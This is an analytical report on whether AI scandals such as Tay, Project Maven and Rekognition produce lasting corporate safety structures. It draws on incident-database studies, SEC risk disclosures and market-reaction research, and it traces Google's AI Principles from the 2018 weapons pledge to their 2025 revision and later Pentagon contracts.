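# Do AI scandals produce lasting safety institutions, or only statements of principle?

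## The claim, and how to test it

Technology companies use the term "responsible AI" for the work of finding and limiting the harm their AI systems may do. It includes testing a hiring model for bias, deciding which customers may buy face recognition, and holding back a chatbot that is not ready for the public. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, dates the start of serious corporate engagement to 2018. It traces the work from improvised efforts by a few advocates to formal roles and policies.

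Over roughly the same years, AI companies repeatedly embarrassed themselves in public. Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016, and in 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US Defense Department. In this report, an "incident" is a publicly reported event in which a company's AI system, or its handling of AI, caused harm or public embarrassment.

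A common account holds that the incidents caused the practice. Wen and Holweg (2023), in *A phenomenological perspective on AI ethical failures*, wrote that ethical principles for AI arise "in response to a series of scandals", but they were defining their terms and did not set out to test the claim. Better evidence comes from inside companies. In late 2019 Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations. The interviewees most often described the work as reactive, and the most common prompt for action was catastrophic media attention. The sample was small and grew by personal recommendation, and 21 of the 26 worked in the United States. But the early studies in the review by Deng and colleagues similarly found that when developers tested for bias at all, they often did so because of a public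 incident or a persistent colleague.

The rival account is that scandals produce documents and little else. In April 2019, after Google dissolved an outside ethics council days after announcing it, the researcher Ben Wagner told a reporter that ethics takes more than a board "without an institutional framework to provide for accountability", and he called the practice "ethics-washing" (Times Republican, *Real or artificial?*, 2019). *Integrated and decoupled corporate social performance* (1999), an earlier study of corporate ethics programmes, found general support for the theory that outside pressure encourages companies to adopt programmes they can easily decouple, meaning that the formal policy has little contact with daily work. Commitment from top managers could produce either decoupled or integrated programmes. More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues read mention that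 companies often rank responsible AI below other AI development.

Both accounts can be true of the same company, since a scandal may cause it to open an office that has no power. We therefore need to ask separately what the incident caused the company to create, what that creation could do, and how long it lasted.

### Three kinds of incident

In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and produced antisemitic abuse shortly after an update that relaxed its safety filters. According to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*, xAI removed the posts, temporarily suspended Grok's text replies and treated the matter as a failure of content controls. Critics focused instead on the decision to relax the filters.

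Other incidents concern a contract or a use. The system may work as its makers intended, and people object for that reason. In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union revealed that Amazon was marketing its face-recognition service, Rekognition, to a county for identifying suspects. A petition with 150,000 signatures followed. Its signatories wanted Amazon to stop selling the service to US government agencies, so a more accurate Rekognition would not have satisfied them.

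Wen and Holweg explain the difference with a distinction from research on reputation. People judge a company's capability (whether it can do something well) and its character (whether it means well). Damage to the first calls for a technical repair, but a company whose character is in doubt needs to show some sign of better intentions, preferably one that an outsider will vouch for. IBM suffered both kinds of damage. In 2018, MIT researchers found that its face-analysis software misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women more than 34% of the time. IBM released a set of a million more varied photographs to help correct the bias, but this repair damaged its reputation for character when reporters found that the pictures came from the photo site Flickr, without the users' consent.

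The remaining kind is a dispute over how a company treats its own critics, such as Google's contested parting with Timnit Gebru, co-leader of its ethical AI team, in December 2020. These disputes can arise without any product failing. Because they start inside the structure that was supposed to prevent scandals, they are unusually good evidence of how much power that structure had. They are also easy to miss in the data. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) explains that the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of reported AI harms drawn mainly from the news, includes only events that implicate an AI system in a harm or near-harm. A dispute over a researcher's departure does not obviously qualify.

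### From apology to legal duty

Companies have responded to incidents with anything from a blog post to a permanent department. Among the usual responses, the stronger ones give people outside the product team more power to constrain the product.

| Response | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Apology | A public acknowledgement that something went wrong |
| Narrow fix | A change to the system or contract that caused the trouble |
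| Principles document | A published text on the values the company's AI work will follow, or the uses it rules out |
| Staff | People whose job is to look for the next problem |
| Review office | A standing internal unit that examines AI projects against company rules before they go ahead |
| Outside board | Advisers or assessors from beyond the company |
| Release gate | A required check before launch, with a named person or body able to stop it |
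| Legally binding duty | An obligation that the company cannot drop by its own decision |

At the bottom of the scale, even an apology counts as a response only if it directly acknowledges the incident, under the rule used by the AIID's editors. For the top of the scale, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) takes nuclear power as one of its models. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can investigate an incident and then change the safety rules for the plants it oversees, and it has done so several times. The paper proposes giving an agency similar power over AI providers, who would have to make the changes it recommended.

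The list ranks each response in its full form, but companies often adopt a weaker version. An outside board that meets four times a year to give advice may constrain a company less than a review office with a veto. Withdrawing a product is hard to rank because it stops the harm faster than any committee could but leaves nobody to examine the next product.

### Four questions for every structure

Because the label on a structure reveals so little, the same four questions apply to all of them:

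1. Did it begin after the incident, and does the company or other good evidence link the two?
2. Could it stop a product?
3. Who paid for it, and who could dissolve it?
4. What was its state after the next race or cost cut?

A company's own account is some evidence that a scandal led to a safety institution, but the company may claim the link to show it learned from a mistake, or deny it to avoid appearing to have given in to pressure. Testimony from insiders is better evidence, as is a rule that closely matches the defect that caused the scandal.

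The second question is whether anyone has the authority to delay, change or block a product against the wishes of the team building it. Rakova and colleagues put the ability to veto, at several levels of an organisation, first among their recommendations, which they drew from interviews and a conference workshop. The best evidence of such authority is a product that someone stopped. The absence of stopped products is harder to interpret, because teams that expect a strict review may fix their products beforehand.

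It matters who funds a review body and who can dissolve it, because reviewers have a reason to go easy on a division that controls their budget or could shut them down. A structure is durable if it still has staff and authority after a change of leadership, cost-cutting or a race with competitors.

### Why timing proves little

A review office that opens three months after a scandal may have opened for unrelated reasons. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000), a reprint of an influential 1983 paper, describes three pressures that make organisations in the same field more alike, none of which requires a scandal. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others on whom a company depends. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others when nobody is sure what works. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members carry the same training and standards from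 employer to employer.

Regulation, customers and staff all influence how organisations handle AI. In the business survey that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey in 2025, 60% of organisations said that the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, had influenced their responsible-AI decisions, and 43% named the EU's AI Act. Only 12% reported no influence from any regulation or standard. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which work on explaining a model's decisions won support inside the company once customers asked for it. Staff can also act before the press does. Several of the organisations that Rakova and colleagues studied set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models due for release. At Google, employees objected to Maven internally before newspapers reported on it, so even in that case the effect of staff protest is hard to separate from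 the effect of scandal.

Companies without a scandal built the same things. In the Stanford survey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2024, and the same share did in 2025. Between those years, the share with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11%. So most organisations with a policy reported no incident of their own that could explain it. The figures are self-reported, exclude China and count only incidents that caused actual harm, so they miss some embarrassments, but they would have to miss a great many to account for that many policies.

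A defender of the scandal account could reply that scandals work at a distance. Some of Rakova's interviewees won arguments in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, found out. A competitor's disaster can also frighten a company. This is plausible, but it makes the claim very hard to refute, because almost any structure built since 2016 came after someone's scandal. The narrower claim, that a company's own incident led to its own structure, is more useful because a test could show it to be false.

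Differences between companies also pose a difficulty for the narrow claim. Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Google all met similar criticism of their face-recognition programmes, but Wen and Holweg found that each responded differently. Amazon blamed misuse by customers, IBM worked on its algorithms, Microsoft called for regulation and outside audits, and Google stopped selling the technology early. If outcry alone determined the response, the four should have responded more similarly. Wen and Holweg suggest that the product's revenue, its place in the company's strategy and the company's stated values explain the differences, though four cases are too few to establish this.

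Arguments from timing remain weak even when backed by statistics. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares reported risk from driverless cars in the six months before and after each of 17 events, including fatal crashes, new regulations and company decisions. Measured risk fell after the first federal policy on such cars in September 2016 and rose after the second, a year later, but neither change was distinguishable from chance. Part of the problem is that companies can react quickly. Uber suspended its tests within nine days of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, so the months after the crash include both the shock and the reaction to it.

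### An invented case

Suppose a company sells hospitals a tool that turns doctors' speech into notes. In March a newspaper reports that the tool sometimes invents symptoms. In May the company opens a six-person accuracy office and cites the newspaper story in its announcement.

So the office followed the incident, and the company itself links the two. But the company's largest customer had been demanding such an office since January as a condition of renewing its contract, so the story may only have sped up its creation. The office can't stop a product. Its charter lets it advise the head of product, who makes the decision. In its first year it objects to two launches; he postpones one and lets the other go ahead. He also pays for the office out of his own budget and can close it. Eighteen months later a rival releases a cheaper tool, four of the six staff move to other work, and the review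 shrinks to a form that engineers fill in about their own releases.

According to the four answers, the review office had mixed origins, no authority, no independence and, in the end, hardly any staff. Someone counting press releases would still record a scandal that produced a review office. It would have made a large difference if the hospital had written the review into its contract, because the head of product could not then have let it lapse without breaking a promise to his biggest customer.

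### Two races

Review takes time that a company in a race believes it can't spare. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this pressure mathematically in a race to artificial general intelligence. A disaster would harm the leader and the follower equally, so the harm cancels out when a developer compares the two positions. A frightening near-miss raises everyone's estimate of that harm but doesn't reduce the pressure to go first. A developer that trusts itself more than it trusts its rival may even speed up. Changing the payoffs can slow the race, for example through legal liability severe enough to affect developers' decisions. The result depends on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything, which fits a race to superhuman AI better than the market for office software.

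Two competitive periods serve as the tests for the fourth question.

- **The chatbot race, from late 2022.** OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In February 2023 Microsoft put a chatbot into its search engine, Bing, and Google announced its own, Bard, which it opened to the public in March.
- **The race over agents and frontier models, 2025 and 2026.** Agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and frontier models are the most capable systems of their day. In February 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the top American systems, and the 2026 AI Index put the leading American model only 2.7% ahead of its best Chinese rival, as ComplexDiscovery reported in *Stanford's 2026 AI Index highlights rapid growth and widening governance gaps*.

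The chatbot race began while technology companies were cutting costs. Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, each announced at least 10,000 layoffs in January 2023, so when a team disappeared that winter, competition and cost-cutting are both possible causes. The later race poses a different problem because it is the only test that a structure founded after 2023 has faced, and it is still going on.

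## How often an AI incident draws any company response

Tay, Project Maven and Rekognition are poor guides to what usually follows an AI incident. People remember them partly because the companies responded, so anyone who generalizes from them will overestimate how often companies do. Estimating the base rate requires a collection that also includes forgotten incidents.

### How the databases fill up

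Researchers mostly rely on three public collections of AI incidents. Anyone can submit a news article to the AIID, and editors check it before adding it. The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository also takes submissions from the public. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the third, which groups news reports from the data service Event Registry. In July 2026 the OECD listed about 16,358 incidents and "hazards", including an open letter in which economists and technology leaders warned about job losses.

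The three collections define an incident differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AIID accepts near-harms and the AIAAIC accepts events that could cause harm, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. The AIID also hosts several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database, so researchers who want to know what it contains usually have to sort the incidents themselves.

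Relying on the news skews all three. Richards and colleagues note that journalists favour surprising or controversial events, and that nearly all the AIID's articles are in English. A handful of people have submitted hundreds of articles each, while most submitters have sent one. One prolific submitter said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when time ran out. The number of articles attached to an incident is therefore a bad measure of public outcry.

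Some AI failures never enter incident databases. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) identified 20 AI-related trading errors since 2010 from financial regulators' websites, none of which appeared in any of four databases. Near-misses also mostly go unrecorded, since AI has no widely used system for reporting them. Outsiders hear little about faults that a company catches first. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors caught the rest.

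These gaps bias a response rate in both directions. A company has more reason to reply once a failure reaches the newspapers, so public replies are probably even rarer across all failures than in the databases. But when a company quietly repairs its system, there may be no article about it, and then the databases include neither the incident nor the response.

### Five official replies

Richards and colleagues downloaded the AI Incident Database (AIID) in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them. Since the beginning of 2023, its editors have applied a "response" tag to reports that contain an official public response from whoever allegedly developed or deployed the system. The company must acknowledge the incident without prompting, and may also explain what happened, why, and how it will prevent a repeat.

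The editors had tagged 163 reports from 48 incidents, or 5.0% of all incidents. The share was only 5.8% among incidents added since tagging began, so the late start explains little of the low rate.

The true rate is even lower than 5%, because when the researchers read the 163 tagged reports, only five met the editors' own definition. If each of the five concerned a different incident, companies gave a proper official response to about one incident in 200. Many of the other reports recorded what victims, campaigners or legislators had said. Others quoted a company answering a journalist or a regulator, often to blame somebody else. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, accused of running articles by invented authors, said an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. The developer of an algorithm for predicting sepsis, which made far more errors in a hospital than advertised,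 pointed out that customers could adjust it.

The official responses included Microsoft's blog post about Tay and a "field incident report" from the company behind a security robot that ran into a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. Google also put out a statement after its Gemini chatbot produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. According to Richards and colleagues, the companies promised to learn and improve but did not explain what they had learnt or would do differently.

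Companies may have responded to some of the other 99.5% of incidents, because the definition excludes any reply that a journalist had to ask for, and the tags cover only articles that somebody submitted. The AIID's editors had hoped that companies would send in their own accounts, but none appears to have done so. Without those accounts, it is harder to link a later review office or policy to a particular incident.

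Having an identifiable organisation to blame did not make a response much more likely. The same organisation had built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents in which both the developer and the deployer were unknown made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with a response, because most of them involved deepfakes and drew responses from people who were not responsible for them. For example, the AIID's editors tagged 21 responses after fake nude images of girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated among students. Parents organised, the police investigated, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images.

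When companies did respond, the law and the victim's identity seem to have affected what they did. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents that drew a response and in which a system harmed users of the company that had built and deployed it. In three, the authorities held the company to account, in some cases under existing trading or data law. In most of the others, the company did little more than acknowledge the problem or temporarily disable a feature. Microsoft answered the Tay incident with a blog post, but it launched an official investigation within a month when one of its systems harmed an organisation. Where another business had built its product on a large developer's language model, the researchers found no response from the developer. These numbers are very small, and two Microsoft incidents can't show that the victim's status made the difference. The findings are consistent,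 though, with the suspicion that companies respond to people who can cause them trouble.

### Repairs without explanations

Companies withdraw or restrict their systems much more often than they explain themselves. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) began with 1,123 AIID incidents that seemed relevant to the oversight of systems already in use. They removed scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other poor fits, which left 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. They used software to search the reports for signs of practices called for in the EU's AI Act, the GDPR and a voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

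In 57.5% of the incidents, the keyword search found some form of recall, suspension or removal, typically after the harm had occurred and under outside pressure. That is more than ten times the share of AIID incidents with a tagged response. The samples differ, and the search is crude and may pick up suspensions ordered by a court or government rather than by the company. But these problems can't easily explain so wide a gap. Continuous monitoring, a standing function that might catch the next failure, showed up in only 9.4% of incidents.

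Mumtaz and colleagues found that organisations detected only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or litigants brought the rest to light. Organisations showed full or partial compliance with the AI Act's duty to monitor systems on the market in 87.5% of the 24 incidents, compared with 5.3% of the others. The researchers call internal monitoring a strong indicator of better compliance and a plausible contributor to it.

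This comparison is much weaker than it looks, because the researchers judged compliance with the monitoring duty partly by how the incident came to light. An incident that internal monitors detected therefore counted towards compliance almost by definition. On the broader NIST framework, where this circularity matters less, the gap shrank to 95.8% against 58.1%. "Compliance" is also a loose term here, since many of the incidents happened before the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. The researchers looked for signs of good governance in news reports. They did not measure whether companies with internal monitoring harmed fewer people or made longer-lasting fixes.

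The researchers also caution that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in general, and that the AIID probably misses failures that such organisations find and fix before anyone else notices. These missing cases make it hard to draw a confident conclusion, because incidents that never became public would be the best evidence that internal monitoring works.

In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract every "mitigation action" from 9,705 news articles in the three databases. They found at least one in 6,893 of the articles, or 71%. They extracted nine from one article about disturbing videos on YouTube's app for children, including an apology, the removal of more than 50 channels and a promise that thousands of people would look for harmful content.

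The 71% is a share of articles, not a rate of company response to incidents, so a heavily covered scandal weighs more than an obscure one. The actions counted include lawsuits, fines and new legislation as well as anything the company did. Rejecting responsibility or refusing to take a system down also counts as a mitigation, under "Avoidance & Denial", one of the categories the researchers had to add to an existing classification. Despite the question in the title, the researchers did not test which actions worked or how long they lasted.

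### What companies tell investors

American securities law provides a record that doesn't depend on a journalist asking for comment. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must regularly file descriptions of the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they may face legal liability if they mislead. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) searches these filings for traces of AI incidents. It covers 9,001 incidents from the three databases, dating from January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in at least one of the incidents.

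Language models sorted the incidents and the relevant passages of the filings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. In samples, their labels closely matched a human coder's. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from both before and after the event, so they could check whether the company had warned of that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so afterwards.

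| | Risk type disclosed before the incident | Risk type not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed afterwards** | Covered: 845 (44.5%) | Eventually disclosed: 99 (5.2%) |
| **Not disclosed afterwards** | Dropped: 7 (0.4%) | Missed: 950 (50.0%) |

Two incidents from November 2024 illustrate the large categories, covered and missed. Google's Gemini told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, warned of that type of harm in its filings just before and after the incident, so it counts as covered. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet mentioned no risk of that type in either filing, so the incident counts as missed.

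The right-hand column holds the 1,049 incidents that could have led a company to disclose a new risk. In 99 of them, or 9%, the company disclosed the risk afterwards. Even these disclosures may have had little to do with the incidents, because nearly two-thirds of them began in 2023 or 2024, when Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were adding new AI risks to their filings anyway. The seven dropped cases followed settled lawsuits or the end of temporary working conditions, and were unrelated to the incidents.

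Companies rarely made substantive changes to their risk disclosures after an incident involving a risk they had already disclosed. Of the 845 such incidents, companies left the relevant passage unchanged after 45% and made edits that added nothing about the risk after another 44%. They revised the passage to reflect the incident's technology, product or harm in 23 cases, about 1% of all 1,901 incidents. After a fatal crash, for example, Tesla revised its passage in July 2022 to mention its Full Self-Driving feature by name. Companies themselves reported another 33 incidents, or 1.7% of the total. Samir Chincholikar and Robin Chawla separately traced AI incidents into later SEC filings and found incident-specific disclosure for 1.3%, according to Allmendinger and colleagues.

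Disclosure in financial filings is only a distant proxy for lasting safety institutions. A company can add a paragraph about AI risk to a filing without hiring anyone or giving anyone the power to delay a launch. It could also create a powerful review office after an incident and never mention it to the SEC. The best reason to care about filings is a study, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, which found that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial reports. But those records were specific to each mine, whereas most AI warnings are general. Allmendinger and colleagues also describe real changes after AI incidents, such as the extra safeguards that Snap added to its chatbot and Cruise's recall of the software in 950 driverless cars. They attribute these changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press, not to disclosure.

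*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) nonetheless found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk in their annual filings rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though often in generic terms. In the matched sample, the share of incidents in the missed category fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies expanded their warnings at about the same time, after ChatGPT's release. Allmendinger and colleagues interpret this as a reaction to a shared shock. If each company had been learning from its own incidents, the warnings should have spread more unevenly.

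The study provides almost no information about private frontier AI companies. OpenAI does not file with the SEC, although the databases link it to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. For the companies the study covers, the figures probably overstate how often they respond to incidents, because any general warning about the relevant type of risk counts as a match.

### Whether investors make incidents expensive

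Companies failed to disclose the type of risk in their filings, before or after the incident, for 33% of incidents in which a system broke down, made errors or came under attack. For harms to society at large, such as disinformation or damage to the news media, the figure was 98%. Allmendinger and colleagues suspect that companies disclose what could cost them money, and the public as a whole can't easily sue. If they are right, whether a scandal produces lasting safety work depends heavily on how much it costs the company.

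*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) gives the most dramatic estimate of the damage to share prices. Over a short period around an incident, shares in the affected companies did 21.04% worse, on average, than would otherwise have been expected. Losses that large could justify heavy spending on safety, but the study covers only five American firms, so one collapse could dominate the average. The firms with incidents also had weaker cash flows and a higher risk of bankruptcy than those without. The incidents may have caused some of that weakness, but investors may also have been selling shares in companies that were already in trouble.

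Corporate misconduct in general offers a larger sample. In *Signalling ESG Misconduct*, Muktadir-Al-Mukit (2026) examined 44,859 news items about environmental, social and governance incidents and found losses in market value of up to $89.78 million. Suppose an AI incident costs a company's shareholders $90 million and good review would prevent one such incident every ten years. Review would then be worth $9 million a year, three times the cost of a small office with an annual budget of $3 million.

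A release gate that imposes a one-month delay on a product earning $1 billion a year postpones about $83 million in revenue. If the company permanently loses just a quarter of that to a faster rival, the delay costs it about $21 million. One such delay a year would cost more than twice what the gate saves. These numbers are invented, apart from the size of the loss, but they show why a company might sincerely fund a responsible-AI team after a scandal and still refuse to let it stop a release.

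Disclosing AI risks in advance may also be a cheaper way to protect the share price. Allmendinger and colleagues cite work by Tianqi Jiang and colleagues, who found that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. Perhaps investors had already taken the risk into account. But if the disclosure itself reduces the reaction, a company can get some protection from a paragraph written by its lawyers, without changing the product.

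There is also little sign of a penalty that lasts after the news fades. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) used 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 to test whether investors demand higher returns from companies that are more exposed to news about AI risks. Of the four kinds of risk tested, only misinformation had a reliable effect, and the peaks in that news mostly reflected policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act. Shen assumed that investors can protect themselves against harms specific to one firm by holding shares in many. On that assumption, a company with a bad safety record would still lose value when an incident cut its profits, but it would not necessarily pay more to raise money afterwards. The method produced no usable measure for discrimination or system failures, so the study can't show whether investors treat those risks differently.

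Even a large financial loss can make a company less cautious. Popchanovska and colleagues describe how Alphabet lost more than $100 billion in market value amid growing criticism of its technical readiness in AI. Investors who fear that a company is falling behind want it to ship better products sooner, not spend longer reviewing them. Air Canada, by contrast, owed only a $482 refund plus legal costs after an incident with its chatbot, and it suspended the chatbot entirely.

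## Principles documents: what Google's pledge did and did not bind

A few people can write a principles document, and a company can publish it within weeks of an incident without hiring anyone, delaying a product or turning away a customer. The company also chooses the wording and can change it later. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work on generative AI, treats principles as precursors to policies, which prescribe concrete actions for particular people.

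### How many texts had a scandal behind them

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents of ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them published after 2016. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18, and most of the rest came from universities, international bodies, charities and professional associations. Transparency appeared in 73 of the documents and fairness in 68, but the issuers disagreed about what these terms meant and how to act on them.

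Later collections are larger. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020), a count done for the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch, found more than 160 guidelines, and *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, 2023) summarised a review of 200. The collections followed different rules, so their totals don't reliably show how fast the number of guidelines grew.

Jobin and colleagues did not record what prompted each document, but their list of issuers allows a rough check of how many had an AI scandal. The 19 company documents appear to come from 16 companies. At least three of these had an AI incident (Google with Maven, Microsoft with Tay and IBM with its face-analysis software). The three issued five of the documents, about a quarter of the company total and 6% of all 84. One of Microsoft's is a set of ten guidelines for people who build chatbots, which is consistent with a response to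 Tay, its own chatbot. But the list also includes the Finnish bank OP Group, the accounting-software maker Sage and Deutsche Telekom, none of which has a well-known AI scandal. A closer search might find a few more incidents, but most organisations that published AI principles were probably copying others, answering customers or, as some critics suspected of the companies, hoping to avoid regulation.

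Only ten of the guidelines in AlgorithmWatch's collection included concrete proposals for enforcement, according to CEPIS's *Analysis calls for practical approach to regulate ethical aspects of AI*. Hagendorff analysed 22 major guidelines and concluded that most often they do not affect decisions in AI development.

Google's AI Principles are a better test than most of these documents, because they followed a known incident and ruled out particular uses.

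### From Maven to the pledge

The Pentagon used Project Maven's analysis of drone footage to help choose targets. In April 2018, Google employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the company's part in the programme. Dozens resigned the following month (Kelleher, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). Google then said it would not renew the contract. Pichai published the principles a week later, on 7 June (AFP, *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons*, 2018).

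So the staff won most of what they wanted before Google published its pledge. The concession was fairly cheap. The contract was worth a few million dollars, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over the work.

Pichai did not mention Maven when he announced the principles. The evidence linking them to Maven is their timing and how closely their text matches the dispute. Two of the four excluded areas were weapons and surveillance, and he added a paragraph on the work Google would still do for the military. A company writing general principles for unrelated reasons would have had little need for that paragraph.

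### What the 2018 text ruled out

Google described the principles as "concrete standards" that would govern its research, products and business decisions. It began with seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety. It then promised not to design or deploy AI in four areas:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, though where there was a material risk of harm Google could proceed if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
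- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- surveillance that breaks international norms;
- technologies meant for purposes that conflict with widely accepted principles of human rights and international law.

Each of these calls for a judgement that Google itself would make. Maven's software sorts drone footage to help an analyst, whose report may help somebody choose a target. A critic would call that directly facilitating injury, while Google could have answered that the software's principal purpose was to sort video. The clause does not settle the question, even though Maven was almost certainly the reason for it.

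The seventh objective left another loophole. In deciding whether to supply a technology, Google would consider whether it was providing a general-purpose tool or building a custom one. This distinction mattered in 2026, when Google sold the military access to the same models it sold to everyone else.

Google also said it would keep working with governments and the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would actively look for more such work. The pledge was therefore not the ban on military contracts that some people remember.

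The text named nobody who would apply the exclusions, although Google did create an internal team to review projects against the principles. The text also set no penalty for a breach and gave outsiders no way to appeal.

### Nearly seven years

The exclusions lasted from June 2018 until February 2025. A copy of Google's *AI Principles* archived in May 2024 still refers to application areas that the company will not pursue. The written pledge therefore survived the early chatbot race and the layoffs of January 2023.

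The pledge's effect on Google's business is harder to establish. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Maven revolt made Google wary of any project for the US defence industry. But the memory of the resignations could have caused that wariness without a published pledge. The wariness also had limits, since Google won a share of the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud-computing contract in December 2022. That contract was compatible with the pledge because renting out computers does not involve designing weapons.

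Project Nimbus strained the pledge further. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion deal to provide cloud services to Israel's public bodies. Breese (2026) reported in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that the contract barred both companies from shutting down the services or denying them to particular government entities. Google has said the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence. But Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, describes Nimbus as supplying advanced AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers.

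Even if Google describes the work accurately, the Nimbus contract term is a problem, because a company that promises to keep its AI out of certain uses needs to be able to refuse a customer who adopts one of them. Google gave up much of that ability in 2021, while the pledge was still on its website. Workers protested against Nimbus in 2024, but Google kept the contract.

### The 2025 revision

On 4 February 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced new principles in a blog post. The new principles replaced the seven objectives and four exclusions with three broad tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Parts of the old exclusions remained in the accompanying text.

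| Excluded in 2018 | What remained in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm | A promise to assess whether benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks" |
| Weapons and technologies that directly facilitate injury | No specific exclusion |
| Surveillance violating internationally accepted norms | No specific exclusion |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | A promise to "stay consistent with" widely accepted principles of both |

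Google's *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the change, gives several reasons for it. AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people used. Governments and standards bodies had published common frameworks. There was also a global competition for leadership in AI. Hassabis and Manyika thought that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies sharing democratic values should help support national security.

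The first two reasons don't explain the deletions very well. The more uses a technology has, the more its developer needs rules about which ones to refuse, and Google did not say that any of the common frameworks contained an equivalent ban on weapons work. The argument from competition and national security does explain the change, because a company can't easily offer its best models to the armed forces while promising to stay away from weapons. By Google's own account, then, the pledge survived the first of the two races, but the second helped to end it.

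Critics objected to how Google made the change as well as to the change itself. When the news agency AFP asked about the missing promises, a Google spokesperson pointed to the blog post, which did not mention them (Fortune, 2025). Senator Markey's office published a letter to Google that called the new language on responsible development vague. According to Alex Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Hassabis later said that nothing about the principles had changed. Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, replied on an internal channel that this contradicted the announcement. Hassabis's statement is false for the weapons and surveillance clauses, which Google's staff had fought over in 2018, though the promises about benefits, risks and international law did survive in some form.

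### Military work since the revision

In December 2025 the US Department of Defense launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform that used Google's Gemini chatbot. In March 2026 Google made Gemini agents available on unclassified systems to the department's workforce of three million. The department counted more than 1.3 million users in the platform's first five months.

In late April, Google amended an existing $200 million contract to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (2026). The agreement states that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Tom's Hardware reported that it also gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions and requires the company to help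 adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Legal experts told Nolan that the stated limits impose no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Google also could not easily detect a breach, because it can't see what users do with the model on networks cut off from the public internet.

On 1 May the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight firms that would supply its classified networks, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. According to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, a Google spokesperson said the company was proud to support national security in areas such as logistics, translation and cybersecurity, and called providing access to its commercial models a responsible approach.

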